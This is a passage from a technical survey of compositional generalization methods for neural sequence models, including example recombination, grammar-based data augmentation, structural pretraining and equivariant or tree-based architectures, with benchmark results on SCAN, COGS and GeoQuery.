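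### Swapping fragments that share a context

Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, replaced the grammar with a single rule. If two fragments ever occur in the same surroundings, then the second can go wherever the first can. The method is called GECA, after the title. A fragment can have gaps in it, and it can include parts of both the input and the output. Here is how GECA makes a new SCAN example:

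```
walk             → WALK                      "walk"/WALK is a complete example
jump             → JUMP                      so is "jump"/JUMP, so they can be swapped
walk left twice  → LTURN WALK LTURN WALK     take a longer example with "walk"
____ left twice  → LTURN ____ LTURN ____     remove "walk" and every WALK
jump left twice  → LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP     insert "jump" and JUMP
```

On the jump split, GECA added 395 examples to the original 12,620, and an LSTM's accuracy rose from 0% to 87%. On the around-right split, it rose from 0% to 82%. The jump result depends on three training examples, the single-word commands "walk", "run" and "look". Without them, GECA could not group "jump" with the other verbs and would generate no new "jump" commands.

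In ordinary language, sharing one context is much weaker evidence that two words are interchangeable. Andreas calls the principle "obviously wrong" as linguistics, since a word like "record" can be a noun or a verb and would make many nouns and verbs look interchangeable. In practice, the frequency of these errors matters most. In a sample of 100 generated GeoQuery examples, 96% were grammatical and 98% had the right meaning, while in a sample of 100 generated from English Wikipedia, 79% were grammatical and only 51% made sense.

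GECA's gains on GeoQuery were correspondingly modest. On a split whose test queries follow patterns absent from training, accuracy rose from 62% to 65% when the outputs were logical forms and from 39% to 49% when they were in SQL, a database language. GECA didn't help on SCHOLAR, a similar dataset whose queries have less nesting and reuse fewer parts.

Akyürek and colleagues, who went on to replace such hand-written rules with a learned recombination network, give the language aⁿbⁿ as an example of where GECA fails. Both aabb and aaabbb belong to it, and GECA can compare them like this:

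```
a [ a ] bb       = aabb
a [aab] bb       = aaabbb       so "a" and "aab" look interchangeable

a [ a ] abbb     = aaabbb
a [aab] abbb     = aaababbb     not in the language
```

The new string still has equal numbers of a's and b's, but one b comes too early. GECA cannot represent the fact that the fragments "a" and "aab" are interchangeable in one position but not in another. A grammar for the language can avoid the error by treating only balanced pieces such as "ab" and "aabb" as phrases.

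GECA also tends to swap very short fragments. On GeoQuery, they averaged about two words or symbols and never exceeded four. *SUBS* (Yang, Zhang and Yang, 2022) instead swaps whole branches of trees that show how a question divides into phrases and what each phrase contributes to the query. Two branches can change places if they have the same main operation, so "largest city in the smallest state in the USA" can replace "largest state" in a question about population. The swapped segments averaged six words or symbols and could be as long as 25. SUBS made 29,039 new examples from 519 training examples, while GECA made 804.

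On the split with new query patterns, an LSTM scored 58% without extra data, 60% with GECA, and 68% with Jia and Liang's grammar. With SUBS, it scored 79% using trees that people had partly annotated by hand and 72% using trees induced by a program. SUBS raised the score of BART, a pretrained Transformer, from 85% to 88% with the annotated trees but left it at 85% with the induced ones.

### Inducing a full grammar and sampling from it

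Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, induced a much more general grammar without annotated trees. Their program starts with one rule for each training example, so at first the grammar is just a list of the data. It then looks for new rules that make old ones unnecessary. If it already has a rule for "jump" and a rule for "jump and …", for instance, it can replace the second with a general rule for "… and …". The program tries to minimize the total cost of the grammar, where a rule with input half α and output half β costs

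|α| + |β| − k₁ ln p(α | β) − k₂ ln p(β | α).

The first two terms count the symbols in the rule, which favors short rules that apply in many places. In the other terms, p(α | β) is the share of training examples with β in the output that also contain α, and p(β | α) is the reverse. A rule gets a larger penalty if its α and β often occur without each other. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the weight of each penalty. On SCAN, this procedure finds a clean grammar of 20 rules.

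The grammar has only one category of phrase, so its rules allow "walk and jump twice" to mean "walk and jump" done twice, when SCAN's correct reading repeats only the jump. Qiu and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by learning a probability for each rule that depends, through a few hidden states, on the rule above it. SCAN needs at least two states, just as a hand-written grammar without such ambiguities needs at least two categories. When they ignored these probabilities and chose rules uniformly, accuracy on the length split fell from 99.2% to 42.0%. NeSS also needed a way to sort words into categories before it could pass this split reliably.

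The final model is T5 fine-tuned on the original data and 100,000 examples sampled from the grammar. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a particular task. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent.

| Test | T5 | T5 with GECA | T5 with grammar samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 14.4 | 10.5 | 99.2 |
| SCAN, very different combinations | 15.4 | 22.8 | 99.4 |
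| COGS | 89.8 | not run | 99.5 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 84.8 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 41.8 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 combined examples | 34.7 | not run | 51.6 |

T5's high starting score on COGS isn't comparable with the 35% that Kim and Linzen reported, because T5 is pretrained and Qiu and colleagues removed the variables from the logical forms. SMCalFlow-CS contains requests to a digital assistant about calendars and company hierarchies. The test requests combine the two, as in "create an event with my manager", and the training data here had only eight such combinations.

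The last two rows are the most informative, because the induced grammar could analyze only 29% of the longer GeoQuery questions and 7% of the combined assistant requests. Training on samples from the grammar still raised T5's accuracy on the inputs the grammar could not analyze, from 35.4% to 61.3% on GeoQuery and from 33.4% to 50.1% on the assistant requests. The network had learned something from the samples that carried over to inputs the grammar could not have generated. Qiu and colleagues also tried keeping the grammar at test time, using its output whenever it had one and T5's output otherwise. That combination scored only 51.7% on the longer GeoQuery questions, compared with 67.8% for the model trained on grammar samples.

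The method still needs a grammar that fits the task reasonably well. Qiu and colleagues couldn't induce a useful one for CFQ, whose queries contain variables and put conditions in an order that doesn't follow the question. This kind of grammar also can't handle a phrase like "Jennifer and Elli and their bosses", because the program has to look up each person's boss separately.

### Which examples to generate

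A synchronous grammar has to match pieces of sentences with pieces of meanings, and this matching is the hard part to induce. Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*, avoided it by using a grammar for the meanings alone. Meanings are written in a formal language, which usually has a known grammar or one that a developer can write. They sampled new meanings from this grammar and used a second network, trained on the original data to map meanings to sentences, to generate a sentence for each.

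They then varied the probabilities of the grammar's rules. One version matched the frequencies in the training set and another matched those in the test set, which would be unavailable in real use. A third was uniform, so that if a category had four rules, each had a probability of one quarter. These are the exact-match accuracies of T5, in percent:

| Rule probabilities | COGS, all | COGS, nested prepositional phrases | COGS, nested clauses | GeoQuery, new patterns | GeoQuery, longer queries | SCAN, longer outputs |
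|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no added data | 91.0 | 24.1 | 32.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| from training set | 92.9 | 51.2 | 43.5 | 74.1 | 56.1 | 8.1 |
| uniform | 95.9 | 87.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| from test set | 99.3 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 80.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 |

Uniform sampling did almost as well as sampling from the test distribution on GeoQuery, and exactly as well on SCAN. Sampling at the training set's frequencies did worse, because it rarely or never produces the structures the test requires. On CFQ, the choice of sampling distribution made little difference, and all three improved accuracy by only two or three points. Yao and Koller blame their hand-written CFQ grammar, which generated many nonsensical queries.

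The nested clauses in COGS are a clear exception. Uniform sampling reached only 50.7% on them, against 95.1% for the test distribution. Yao and Koller suggest that this is because each further clause requires two more rules, while each further prepositional phrase requires only one, so sampling rules uniformly produces few sentences with deeply nested clauses.

Uniform sampling worked well for Yao and Koller but badly for Qiu and colleagues on SCAN, and the two groups used different kinds of grammar. Qiu and colleagues' grammar relied on learned probabilities to rule out wrong readings. Yao and Koller's grammar generated only meanings, so sampling its rules uniformly could not attach a wrong reading to a sentence. Their reverse network, which produced sentences from meanings, did make mistakes, and it reproduced the exact reference sentence for only 8.6% of the meanings in SCAN's length test.

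### Does the network still have to generalize?

Moisio and colleagues object that data augmentation methods like these often work by putting the test structures into the training set. The better a method does this, the less the network has to generalize. In their view, the methods of Qiu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues succeeded in practice by recovering test examples. In their own experiments on type diversity, Moisio and colleagues add other structures to the training set and leave out the one being tested.

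The objection clearly applies to some of the SCAN results. On a split that holds out commands of the form "jump right" or "walk right", SUBS raised an LSTM's accuracy from 0% to 100%, but its new training examples included 3,351 of the 4,476 test items. Qiu and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a language of only 20,910 commands, so they almost certainly drew many test items too. Uniform sampling matched test sampling on SCAN's length split because both covered every meaning in the test set.

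Exact copies of test items don't explain all the gains, though. GECA regenerated only 5% of the test items on the jump split and 1% on around-right. Yao and Koller's uniform samples for COGS contained none of the test sentences and only 0.2% of the test meanings. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, T5 improved on questions that the grammar could not produce.

A broader version of the objection is harder to answer, because even when the generated data contain no test items, they usually contain the kind of structure that was missing. GECA's swapping rule puts "jump" into longer commands by treating it as interchangeable with words like "walk", so the network no longer has to infer this from one isolated example. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working parser, but it limits what we can conclude about learning from the SCAN and COGS results. They show that a standard network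 can do the task without a grammar at test time, but not whether it could have found the generalization without one in training.

### Pretraining on transducers

A symbolic device can also shape a network before anyone has chosen the task. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2023), in *SIP*, pretrained a Transformer to imitate a large number of automatically generated finite-state transducers. For each example, the Transformer received a description of one transducer and an input string, and had to predict the transducer's output. Memorizing any single transducer would not be enough, so the Transformer had to learn how to follow a description.

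A real task comes with examples but no description of a transducer, so for fine-tuning, Lindemann and colleagues replaced the description with a sequence of adjustable vectors, trained along with the rest of the network. If the task resembles something a transducer can do, training can find vectors that serve as the missing description. The final system contains no transducer. This pretraining improved systematic generalization and learning from few examples on tasks similar to finite-state transduction.

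A tendency to behave like a finite-state transducer is of limited use for deeply nested sentences. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, applied the same idea to trees. They call this method STEP. It uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on and label the link, for example as a subject or an object. A transformation assigns one of 14 operations to each kind of link. For "Mary saw a cat", different operations on the object link give different outputs:

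```
object → keep order    Mary saw a cat
object → reverse       a cat Mary saw
object → bracket       Mary saw ( obj a cat )
object → ignore        Mary saw
```

An automatic parser analyzed 2.1 million English sentences, and a program applied two random transformations to each. T5 had to predict the result from the sentence and the list of operations, without the tree, so it had to infer which words formed the object. As in SIP, adjustable vectors replaced the list of operations during fine-tuning.

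### What the pretraining improved

With only 100 training examples, STEP raised T5's accuracy at turning active sentences into passive ones from 40.2% to 57.9%. On chunking, dividing a sentence into short labeled phrases, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 53.8%. To check whether these gains came just from learning syntax, Lindemann and colleagues trained another copy of T5 to write out the dependency trees. It scored 45.0% on the passive task and 39.9% on chunking, so practice at transforming trees helped more than practice at producing them. Neither kind of pretraining helped with a third task, rewriting sentences to emphasize a verb, where every version scored below 4%.

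On SLOG, the overall gain was small, from 77.6% to 79.3%, which is within the variation between runs. (This version of SLOG has no variables in its logical forms, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier maximum of 40.6%.) The average also hides large changes in both directions:

| SLOG category | T5 | T5 with STEP |
|---|---|---|
| phrases modifying nouns in new positions | 79.5% | 87.5% |
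| deeper nesting | 71.1% | 79.8% |
| questions in new contexts | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| gaps in new positions | 81.4% | 47.6% |

A gap is the place in a sentence that a question word or relative pronoun stands for, such as the missing object after "see" in "what did Mary see?". The large drop on gaps suggests that a bias towards one family of tree operations can hurt when the task needs something else. Even within the nesting category, the benefit went beyond copying the pretraining data. STEP improved accuracy on center embedding at depth five or more by 8 points, although Lindemann and colleagues found no evidence of center embedding even two levels deep in the sentences they had parsed.

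Another test of STEP used ATIS, with training queries of up to three conditions and test queries of four or more. STEP raised accuracy from 32.0% to 38.4%, close to the 41.4% of a specialized parser whose results varied much more between runs. T5 trained to write out trees scored only 27.5%. On a random split of ATIS, STEP was slightly worse than plain T5.

Moisio and colleagues' objection has little force against these results, because the pretraining used neither the tasks' meaning representations nor their test structures as such. Lindemann and colleagues also found direct evidence that the network reused what it had learned. A Transformer has many attention heads, components that determine which other positions in the input each word draws on. In their network, some heads looked up the operation for a particular kind of link. When the network processed an object, for example, one head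 focused on the instruction for objects.

They then fine-tuned the model on ten new artificial transformations, this time without giving it the instructions. Blocking the relevant heads from reading the adjustable vectors lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, while blocking randomly chosen look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. The relevant heads also mattered for forming passives, but not for emphasizing verbs, the task on which STEP had not helped.

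### Pretraining on formal languages

Other researchers have pretrained networks only to predict the next symbol in strings from a formal language. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this before training language models on ordinary text. The most useful formal languages had hierarchical dependencies, like those between opening and closing brackets. A model with a billion parameters, or adjustable weights, needed a third fewer training tokens to predict text as accurately as a model without this pretraining, and it did better on tests of grammar. Attention heads that formed during the bracket training remained important when the model later processed English syntax.

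The symbolic contribution is much smaller here than in STEP, since the formal strings contain no English words and no information about what sentences mean. The evidence for systematic generalization is also less direct, because predicting text more efficiently is different from the structural generalization that COGS and SLOG test.

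## Recombining examples without any grammar

GECA relies on a swapping rule that a person wrote, and the other augmentation methods rely on grammars or trees. Akyürek and colleagues wanted a network to learn for itself how to recombine examples. Their 2020 method, R&R (short for "recombine and resample"), is the most direct attempt to show that symbolic scaffolding is unnecessary. It has four steps:

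1. A recombination network learns to rebuild each training example from two others, called prototypes.
2. The network receives new pairs of prototypes and writes new examples.
3. A filter keeps the new examples that contain a rare word or tag.
4. An ordinary LSTM trains on the original examples and the new ones.

### Learning to recombine

R&R treats an example as one string, with the input followed by the output. Here is how it could produce a new "jump" command for SCAN:

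```
training    prototype 1   walk twice after look  →  LOOK WALK WALK
            prototype 2   run                    →  RUN
            target        run twice after look   →  LOOK RUN RUN

sampling    prototype 1   walk twice after look  →  LOOK WALK WALK
            prototype 2   jump                   →  JUMP
            new example   jump twice after look  →  LOOK JUMP JUMP
```

During training the target is a real example, so the network's output can be compared with it. After training on many such triples, the network can insert "jump" into a longer command, although "jump" appears only on its own in the training set.

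The recombination network is trained to maximize

Σ_d Σ_(d₁,d₂)∈N(d) log p(d | d₁, d₂),

where d is a training example and N(d), its neighborhood, is a set of prototype pairs suitable for rebuilding it. In words, the network should give each real example a high probability when it sees a suitable pair. The formula comes from a model in which every example arises by rewriting a random pair, so that the probability of d is an average over all pairs. SCAN's jump split has more than 12,000 training examples and therefore over 140 million pairs, too many to add up. Leaving out the pairs outside N(d) can only lower the total, and the average of some logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average. Apart from a constant, the formula is therefore a lower bound on the log probability of the data, and raising it pushes that probability up.

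Akyürek and colleagues chose the neighborhoods by hand. For the jump split, d₁ has to be similar to d but lack at least one of its words or actions, and d₂ has to resemble whatever is missing. This usually pairs a long example with a short one, as above. For the around-right split, both prototypes are long and resemble d, and they differ from each other by one word.

To write each new word or action w, the network mixes four sources:

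p(w) = β₀ p_write(w) + β₁ p_copy,out(w) + β₂ p_copy,1(w) + β₃ p_copy,2(w).

The first source picks from the whole vocabulary, as in any sequence model. The other three copy from the string written so far, prototype 1 and prototype 2, respectively. The weights β add up to 1, and the network recalculates them at every step. In the example, the network could copy "jump" from prototype 2 and "twice after look" from prototype 1. The version for SCAN combines the sources slightly differently and randomly disables half of the first source during training, which pushes the network to copy more.

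### Filtering the samples and training the final network

The filter gives each new example a weight u:

u(d) = 1 if minₜ p(dₜ) < ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here p(dₜ) is the probability that the word, action or tag at position t appears in any given example, and ε is a threshold. An example counts only if its rarest item is rarer than the threshold. The final LSTM, with weights θ, then maximizes

(1/|D|) Σ_(x,y)∈D log p_θ(y | x) + E_(x,y)∼p̃ [ u(x,y) log p_θ(y | x) ].

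The first term is the average log probability of the correct output y for an input x in the original training set D. The second is the same quantity for examples drawn from p̃, the recombination network's distribution, with rejected examples contributing zero. On SCAN, Akyürek and colleagues generated only 400 new examples. These made up about 1% of the final network's training on the jump split and 20% on around-right.

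### Results on SCAN

| Source of added examples | jump | around-right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% |
| GECA, as Andreas reported it | 87% | 82% |
| GECA, rerun by Akyürek and colleagues | 100% | 98% |
| a network that uses no prototypes, no filter | 0% | 0% |
| one prototype, with filter | no samples passed | 17% |
| two prototypes, with filter | 87% | 75% |
| two prototypes, no filter | 88% | 82% |

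R&R took an LSTM from complete failure to mostly correct answers without a grammar or a hand-written swapping rule, but it was less accurate than GECA. Its 87% on the jump split matches the figure Andreas published for GECA, but Akyürek and colleagues used a better final LSTM, with which GECA scored 100%. The difference between R&R and GECA was statistically significant on around-right but not on jump. NeSS, which uses a stack, had already reached 100% on both splits.

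The filter contributed nothing on SCAN. This makes sense for the around-right split, because the filter looks for individual rare words, while the split withholds a combination of two familiar ones.

Without copying, accuracy on the jump split fell from 88% to 0%. Akyürek and colleagues also tried using the recombination network to answer test commands directly, which gave 57% accuracy. An ordinary LSTM trained on the network's samples therefore did much better than the network itself.

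### Eight examples of a tense

The second test requires a model to take a real inflected word from Spanish, Swahili or Turkish and give its dictionary form and grammatical tags. For the Turkish word "düşündüler" ("they thought"), the answer is the verb "düşünmek" with tags including third person, plural and past tense. Each training set had 1,000 words, of which eight were in the past tense and eight in the future. Akyürek and colleagues added 180 generated examples and repeated the experiment with five different selections of words per language.

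They mainly report F1, which gives partial credit by combining the share of predicted items that are right with the share of right items that the model predicted. These are the scores on past and future forms, in percent:

| Added examples | F1: Spanish | Swahili | Turkish | Exact match: Spanish | Swahili | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66 | 75 | 69 | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| GECA | 66 | 76 | 69 | 14 | 15 | 21 |
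| GECA, with filter | 72 | 81 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| no prototypes, with filter | 70 | 84 | 73 | 18 | 34 | 24 |
| one prototype, with filter | 72 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 35 | 30 |
| two prototypes, with filter | 71 | 82 | 75 | 20 | 27 | 25 |

The one-prototype version of R&R matched or beat GECA's F1 score in all three languages, even when GECA used the filter. It still led by two to four points on past- and future-tense words whose exact set of tags never appeared in training, which is the closest thing here to a test of new combinations. Scores on more common word forms barely changed.

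The results are less favorable when measured by exact match. GECA with the filter was ahead in Spanish, and no method got more than 35% of the analyses completely right. When Akyürek and colleagues doubled the examples to sixteen per tense, GECA with the filter also overtook the one-prototype version in Turkish, by 42% to 35%.

Much of the improvement in F1 came from filtering rather than recombination. In Swahili, filtering the samples from a plain network with no prototypes raised F1 by nine points, and adding a prototype raised it by only one more. Showing the LSTM the existing rare words more often gained two points at most, so it did need new examples, but it didn't much matter whether a network had built them from pieces of old ones.

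Akyürek and colleagues conclude that their method performs as well as complex symbolic models in clean domains and better in natural ones. The morphology results are weak support for the second claim, because the only symbolic method in the comparison was GECA, which uses a single swapping rule. The comparison didn't include a finite-state transducer, a traditional tool for analyzing word forms.

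### Learning from wrong examples

The recombination network makes many mistakes. On SCAN, 74% of its new examples were exactly right for the jump split and 40% for the around-right split. Akyürek and colleagues checked 50 Turkish samples by hand, and only 14% of the new ones were exactly right.

Some of the bad examples do no harm because their inputs are malformed and would never occur in a test. Others are nearly right, such as a Turkish sample that pairs "bakmayacak mıyım?" ("will I not look?") with seven tags, all correct except one that wrongly marks the verb as plural. Training on this sample still teaches the LSTM something about the future tense, which helps explain why F1 improved more convincingly than exact match.

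The final network also needs few good examples. Lake and Baroni's network needed only 32 different "jump" commands to get most of the others right. If 74% of R&R's 400 samples were right, R&R supplied almost 300 good examples.

The final LSTM can get commands right that the recombination network gets wrong. For "walk twice after jump twice", the recombination network generated JUMP JUMP JUMP WALK, but the LSTM trained on its samples gave the correct answer, JUMP JUMP WALK WALK. Presumably the many correct commands with "twice" and "after" in the original training set outweighed one bad example. The LSTM also answered "run right after jump twice" correctly, although the recombination network had never generated that command and, when given it, produced LOOK LOOK RTURN JUMP.

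### How weak is the bias?

Akyürek and colleagues conclude that an inductive bias weaker than those described in earlier work can correct "some failures of systematicity". The SCAN results support this, since R&R contains no rule about verbs or "twice" and the network has to learn from the examples where a copied word should go.

People still shaped the outcome in several ways. The neighborhoods differ from task to task, and the one for the jump split trains the network to take a word from a short example and put it into a long one, which is what the "jump" test requires. For morphology, Akyürek and colleagues chose neighbors by comparing tags and dictionary forms. They suggest that future work could let the model find useful groups of prototypes itself.

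Copying is also a substantial bias. A copying operation works the same way for every word, much as the symbol V in a grammar stands for any verb. It spares the network from learning to reproduce each word separately, though the network must still learn where the word belongs. The drop to 0% without copying suggests that learning from recombined examples was not enough by itself.

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) had already raised a version of Moisio and colleagues' objection that some augmentation methods remove the systematic difference between training and test data. Patel and colleagues prefer to leave "jump" isolated and add other verbs to the training set.

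The objection is a good reason not to credit the final LSTM with the whole result, but it is weaker against R&R as a complete system. The 400 samples could cover at most about 5% of the 7,700 test commands. More importantly, the recombination network learned from the original training set, so it had to get from "jump" to longer commands without help, whereas GECA relies on a hand-written rule for that step.

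The more serious limit is that Akyürek and colleagues did not test on SCAN's length split or on any task with deeply nested phrases. Their results therefore concern new uses of words and new combinations of words within familiar patterns.

### From recombined examples to word lists

In *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, two of the three researchers, Akyürek and Andreas (2021), next replaced R&R's prototypes with an explicit table that pairs input words with output symbols. They describe the prototypes as an implicit lexicon, meaning that the prototypes show which word goes with which symbol. At each step, an LSTM can either write a symbol as usual or pick an input word and output its translation from the table.

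A simple procedure fills in the table before training. The strictest version pairs a word with a symbol only if both appear in exactly the same examples. With a somewhat looser version, the LSTM reached 92% on jump, 95% on around-right and 82% on COGS, up from 51% on COGS without the table. When the LSTM had to learn the table during training, it scored only 56% on COGS, so although the table is far less than a grammar, the network still needed to be given a way to build it.

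Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, then proved why word lists can be enough to create valid examples. Their lexicon gives every symbol a type τ, such as "verb", and a relation ε that links symbols with the same meaning, such as "jump" and JUMP. Suppose that some procedure C can tell whether an example x is correct from these two things alone:

correct(x) = C(τ(x), ε(x)).

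If f swaps "jump" with "walk" and JUMP with WALK throughout the example, the types and links stay the same. C therefore has the same input as before, so correct(f(x)) = correct(x), meaning the new example is correct if the old one was. C acts as the grammar, but the proof doesn't require knowing what C is.

The guarantee holds only if the types are right, and in practice Akyürek and Andreas infer them from shared contexts, as GECA does. Their method raised an LSTM from 66% to 81% on COGS, still well below LeAR and T5 with grammar samples. It swaps only single symbols, so it can't produce an example longer than those in the training set.

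SeqMix, from *Sequence-Level Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2020), is even less structured. It softly blends pairs of examples without matching their parts, and it reached 49% on jump but 0% on around-right.

### Where swapping words stops working

Li, Wei and Lian (2023), in *Learning to Substitute Spans towards Improving Compositional Generalization*, separated the lexical and structural categories of COGS. They compared the 2022 word-swapping method with their own method, SpanSub, which can also exchange longer stretches of a sentence:

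| COGS test | LSTM | with word swaps | with SpanSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| known words in new positions | 69.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| "the cake on the plate" as a subject | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| deeper stacks of prepositional phrases | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| deeper nesting of clauses | 0.9% | 0.7% | 7.2% |

Swapping words nearly solved the lexical categories but did not improve performance on the structural ones. This is expected, because exchanging one noun for another doesn't change a sentence's structure. Liu and colleagues had made the same point when they introduced LeAR, saying that recombining words is important but not sufficient.

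SpanSub relies on trees, so its gains on structure don't show that recombination can succeed without explicit structure. It converts the logical form of a COGS sentence into a tree, then exchanges only stretches of the sentence that correspond to a connected piece of that tree. Li and colleagues did not test R&R, whose recombination network can copy whole phrases as well as single words, so we can't tell from the failure of word swaps how R&R would do on new structures.

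## Weak preferences in the architecture instead of rules

R&R depended on a mechanism that copies any word in the same way, with no rule about verbs or "twice". Some other architectural preferences of this kind are settings that could suit almost any Transformer. Others build in facts about word classes or operations on trees, and these are harder to distinguish from rules.

### Relative positions, shared layers and longer training

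A Transformer compares all the words in a string at once, so it needs separate information about their order. The original design adds a vector to each word for its absolute position, such as fifth or thirtieth. A network trained on outputs of at most 22 actions has never used the vector for position 30, and may have learned that outputs always end by position 22. With relative positions, the network uses the distance between two words. "Two places to the left" means the same thing at position 5 and at position 30, so what the network learns at one position carries over to others.

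Similarly, sharing weights across layers makes whatever a Transformer has learned to do available at every step of computation. A Transformer passes its input through a series of layers, which normally have separate weights. If an early layer has learned only to reverse and a later one only to copy, the network can't carry out a PCFG command that nests "reverse" and "copy" in the opposite order.

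Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, tried both changes on small Transformers without pretraining. They also trained the models for longer and adjusted settings such as the scale of the word and position vectors. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | Earlier Transformer | Retrained | Relative positions | Shared layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
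| SCAN, outputs longer than 26 | 0 | 30 | 72 | 21 | 100 |
| PCFG, unseen combinations | 72 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 96 |
| PCFG, longer commands | 50 | 65 | unstable | 78 | 85 |
| COGS | 35 | 80 | 81 | 78 | 77 |
| CFQ, very different combinations | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

On COGS, nearly all of the improvement came from training rather than architecture. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stops improving. That accuracy reaches nearly 100% early on, while accuracy on new combinations keeps rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. The original setup was also fragile, since changing the random seed from 1 to 2 cut accuracy to 2.5%. Kim and Linzen's 35% is therefore weak evidence of what a Transformer can learn. But a score of 81%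 is no evidence of structural generalization, because a model could reach it and still fail every structural category.

The SCAN result needs a similar qualification because it depends on the length cutoff. With the usual cutoff of 22 actions, relative positions raised accuracy only from 0% to 20%, with or without shared layers. About 80% of the test commands at that cutoff involve combinations that never occur in training, such as "around" with "thrice". Raising the cutoff to 26 puts examples of those combinations into the training set, so the test becomes mostly one of length. Relative positions and shared layers solved the length problem, but not the problem of unseen combinations.

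In the same month, a second group tested a wider range of designs on twelve tasks in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021). Six of the tasks were simple procedures such as adding numbers or reversing a list. A small standard Transformer averaged 13.7% accuracy. Relative positions brought the average to about 35%, a copying mechanism to 40%, and shared layers in a larger network to 53%. With relative positions alone, accuracy at adding numbers longer than those in training rose from 0.5% to 98.8%. This task probably benefited most because each digit has to line up with the digit in the same column.

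Some changes helped on fewer tasks. Sharing layers lowered accuracy on COGS in most comparisons. On SCAN's jump split, scores stayed below 2% with every change Ontañón and colleagues tried, because changes to positions or layers do not help a model learn that "jump" behaves like "walk".

They did reach 78.4% on COGS, including 68% on deeper stacks of prepositional phrases and 30% on sentences whose subject is a phrase like "the cake on the plate", but on a changed task. The network gave each word five tags, one of which identified the word it depends on, and a fixed program assembled the logical form from the tags. Those links between words amount to a tree, so the gain on structure came with a symbolic output format designed for COGS.

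### Permutation equivariance

The jump split calls for a preference about words. Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, proposed that swapping two verbs in a command should always swap the corresponding actions in the output. A function f with this property is equivariant. Formally, for every permutation g in a chosen set,

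f(g · x) = g · f(x),

where g · x is the command x after g has replaced its words. The set has to form a group, which means that it contains the permutation that changes nothing, and that undoing a permutation or doing two in a row gives another member. For SCAN's verbs, four permutations are enough, obtained by repeating a single shift:

```
g:  walk → look → run → jump → walk      (and the same for WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP)

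f(run twice)   =  RUN RUN                           learned in training
f(jump twice)  =  f(g · run twice)
               =  g · f(run twice)
               =  g · (RUN RUN)  =  JUMP JUMP       follows from equivariance
```

The network has this property before training begins, whatever its weights. It represents each word as four rows of numbers, one for each permutation, and computes them with shared weights so that replacing "run" with "jump" only rearranges the rows. Every later layer preserves the rearrangement, and the output layer turns it back into a choice of action, so learning "run twice" is the same as learning "jump twice".

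Gordon and colleagues' network scored 99.1% on the jump split and 92.0% on the around-right split, where the permutations swap "left" and "right" instead of verbs. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, raised both scores to 100% with a different equivariant network. On the length split, however, Gordon and colleagues' network scored only 15.9%, and White and Cotterell's scored only 28.5%.

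The definition of equivariance explains the low scores. Swapping one verb for another never changes the number of actions, so equivariance lets the network generalize from a training command only to other commands with outputs of the same length. The training set has no commands like "walk around right thrice" for any of the four verbs, so the network has no example to generalize from.

The guarantee is also limited, because a single shift changes every verb in a command together. Shifting "walk after run" therefore produces only four of the 16 possible pairs of verbs. White and Cotterell addressed this by splitting their network into two parts. One part selects the input word that each action comes from, and receives only word classes, so "walk left after run" becomes "verb direction after verb". The other part translates the selected word. In the example they tracked during training, all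 16 commands soon had the same probability.

This bias states no rule for "twice" or "after", but someone has to tell the network which words form a class. A class of interchangeable verbs works much like the symbol V in a grammar. Akyürek and Andreas used the same symmetry to make new training examples, but they inferred the classes from data. White and Cotterell call the need to specify the group a key limitation for real language, where few words are interchangeable everywhere. Attempts to scale the idea have been modest. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) describes earlier equivariant fine-tuning of pretrained models as limited to small groups, and its own extension of SCAN used a group of eight permutations.

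### A network that blends tree operations

The Differentiable Tree Machine has a much stronger bias, because its three basic operations act on whole trees. "Left" returns a tree's left branch, "right" returns its right branch, and "cons" joins two trees under a new root. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, made an earlier version smaller and faster, and extended it from trees to ordinary strings.

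Every position in a tree has a number, and each operation is simple arithmetic on those numbers:

```
            1                left:   keep the even positions, n → n/2
          /   \              right:  keep the odd ones above 1, n → (n−1)/2
         2     3             cons:   first tree n → 2n, second tree n → 2n+1,
        / \   / \                    new root at 1
       4   6 5   7
```

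"Left", for example, moves the node at position 2 to the root and the nodes at positions 4 and 6 to positions 2 and 3. Each node contains a vector, which the operation moves in the same way whatever its values are. A word that was not in the training data therefore moves just as a familiar one does. Smolensky, one of the researchers, had used the same separation of content and position in his tensor products.

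Ordinary training needs gradual changes, and choosing one operation over another is an abrupt one. At each step, the machine therefore does all three and adds up the results:

O = w_L left(T_L) + w_R right(T_R) + w_C [cons(T_CL, T_CR) + s at the root].

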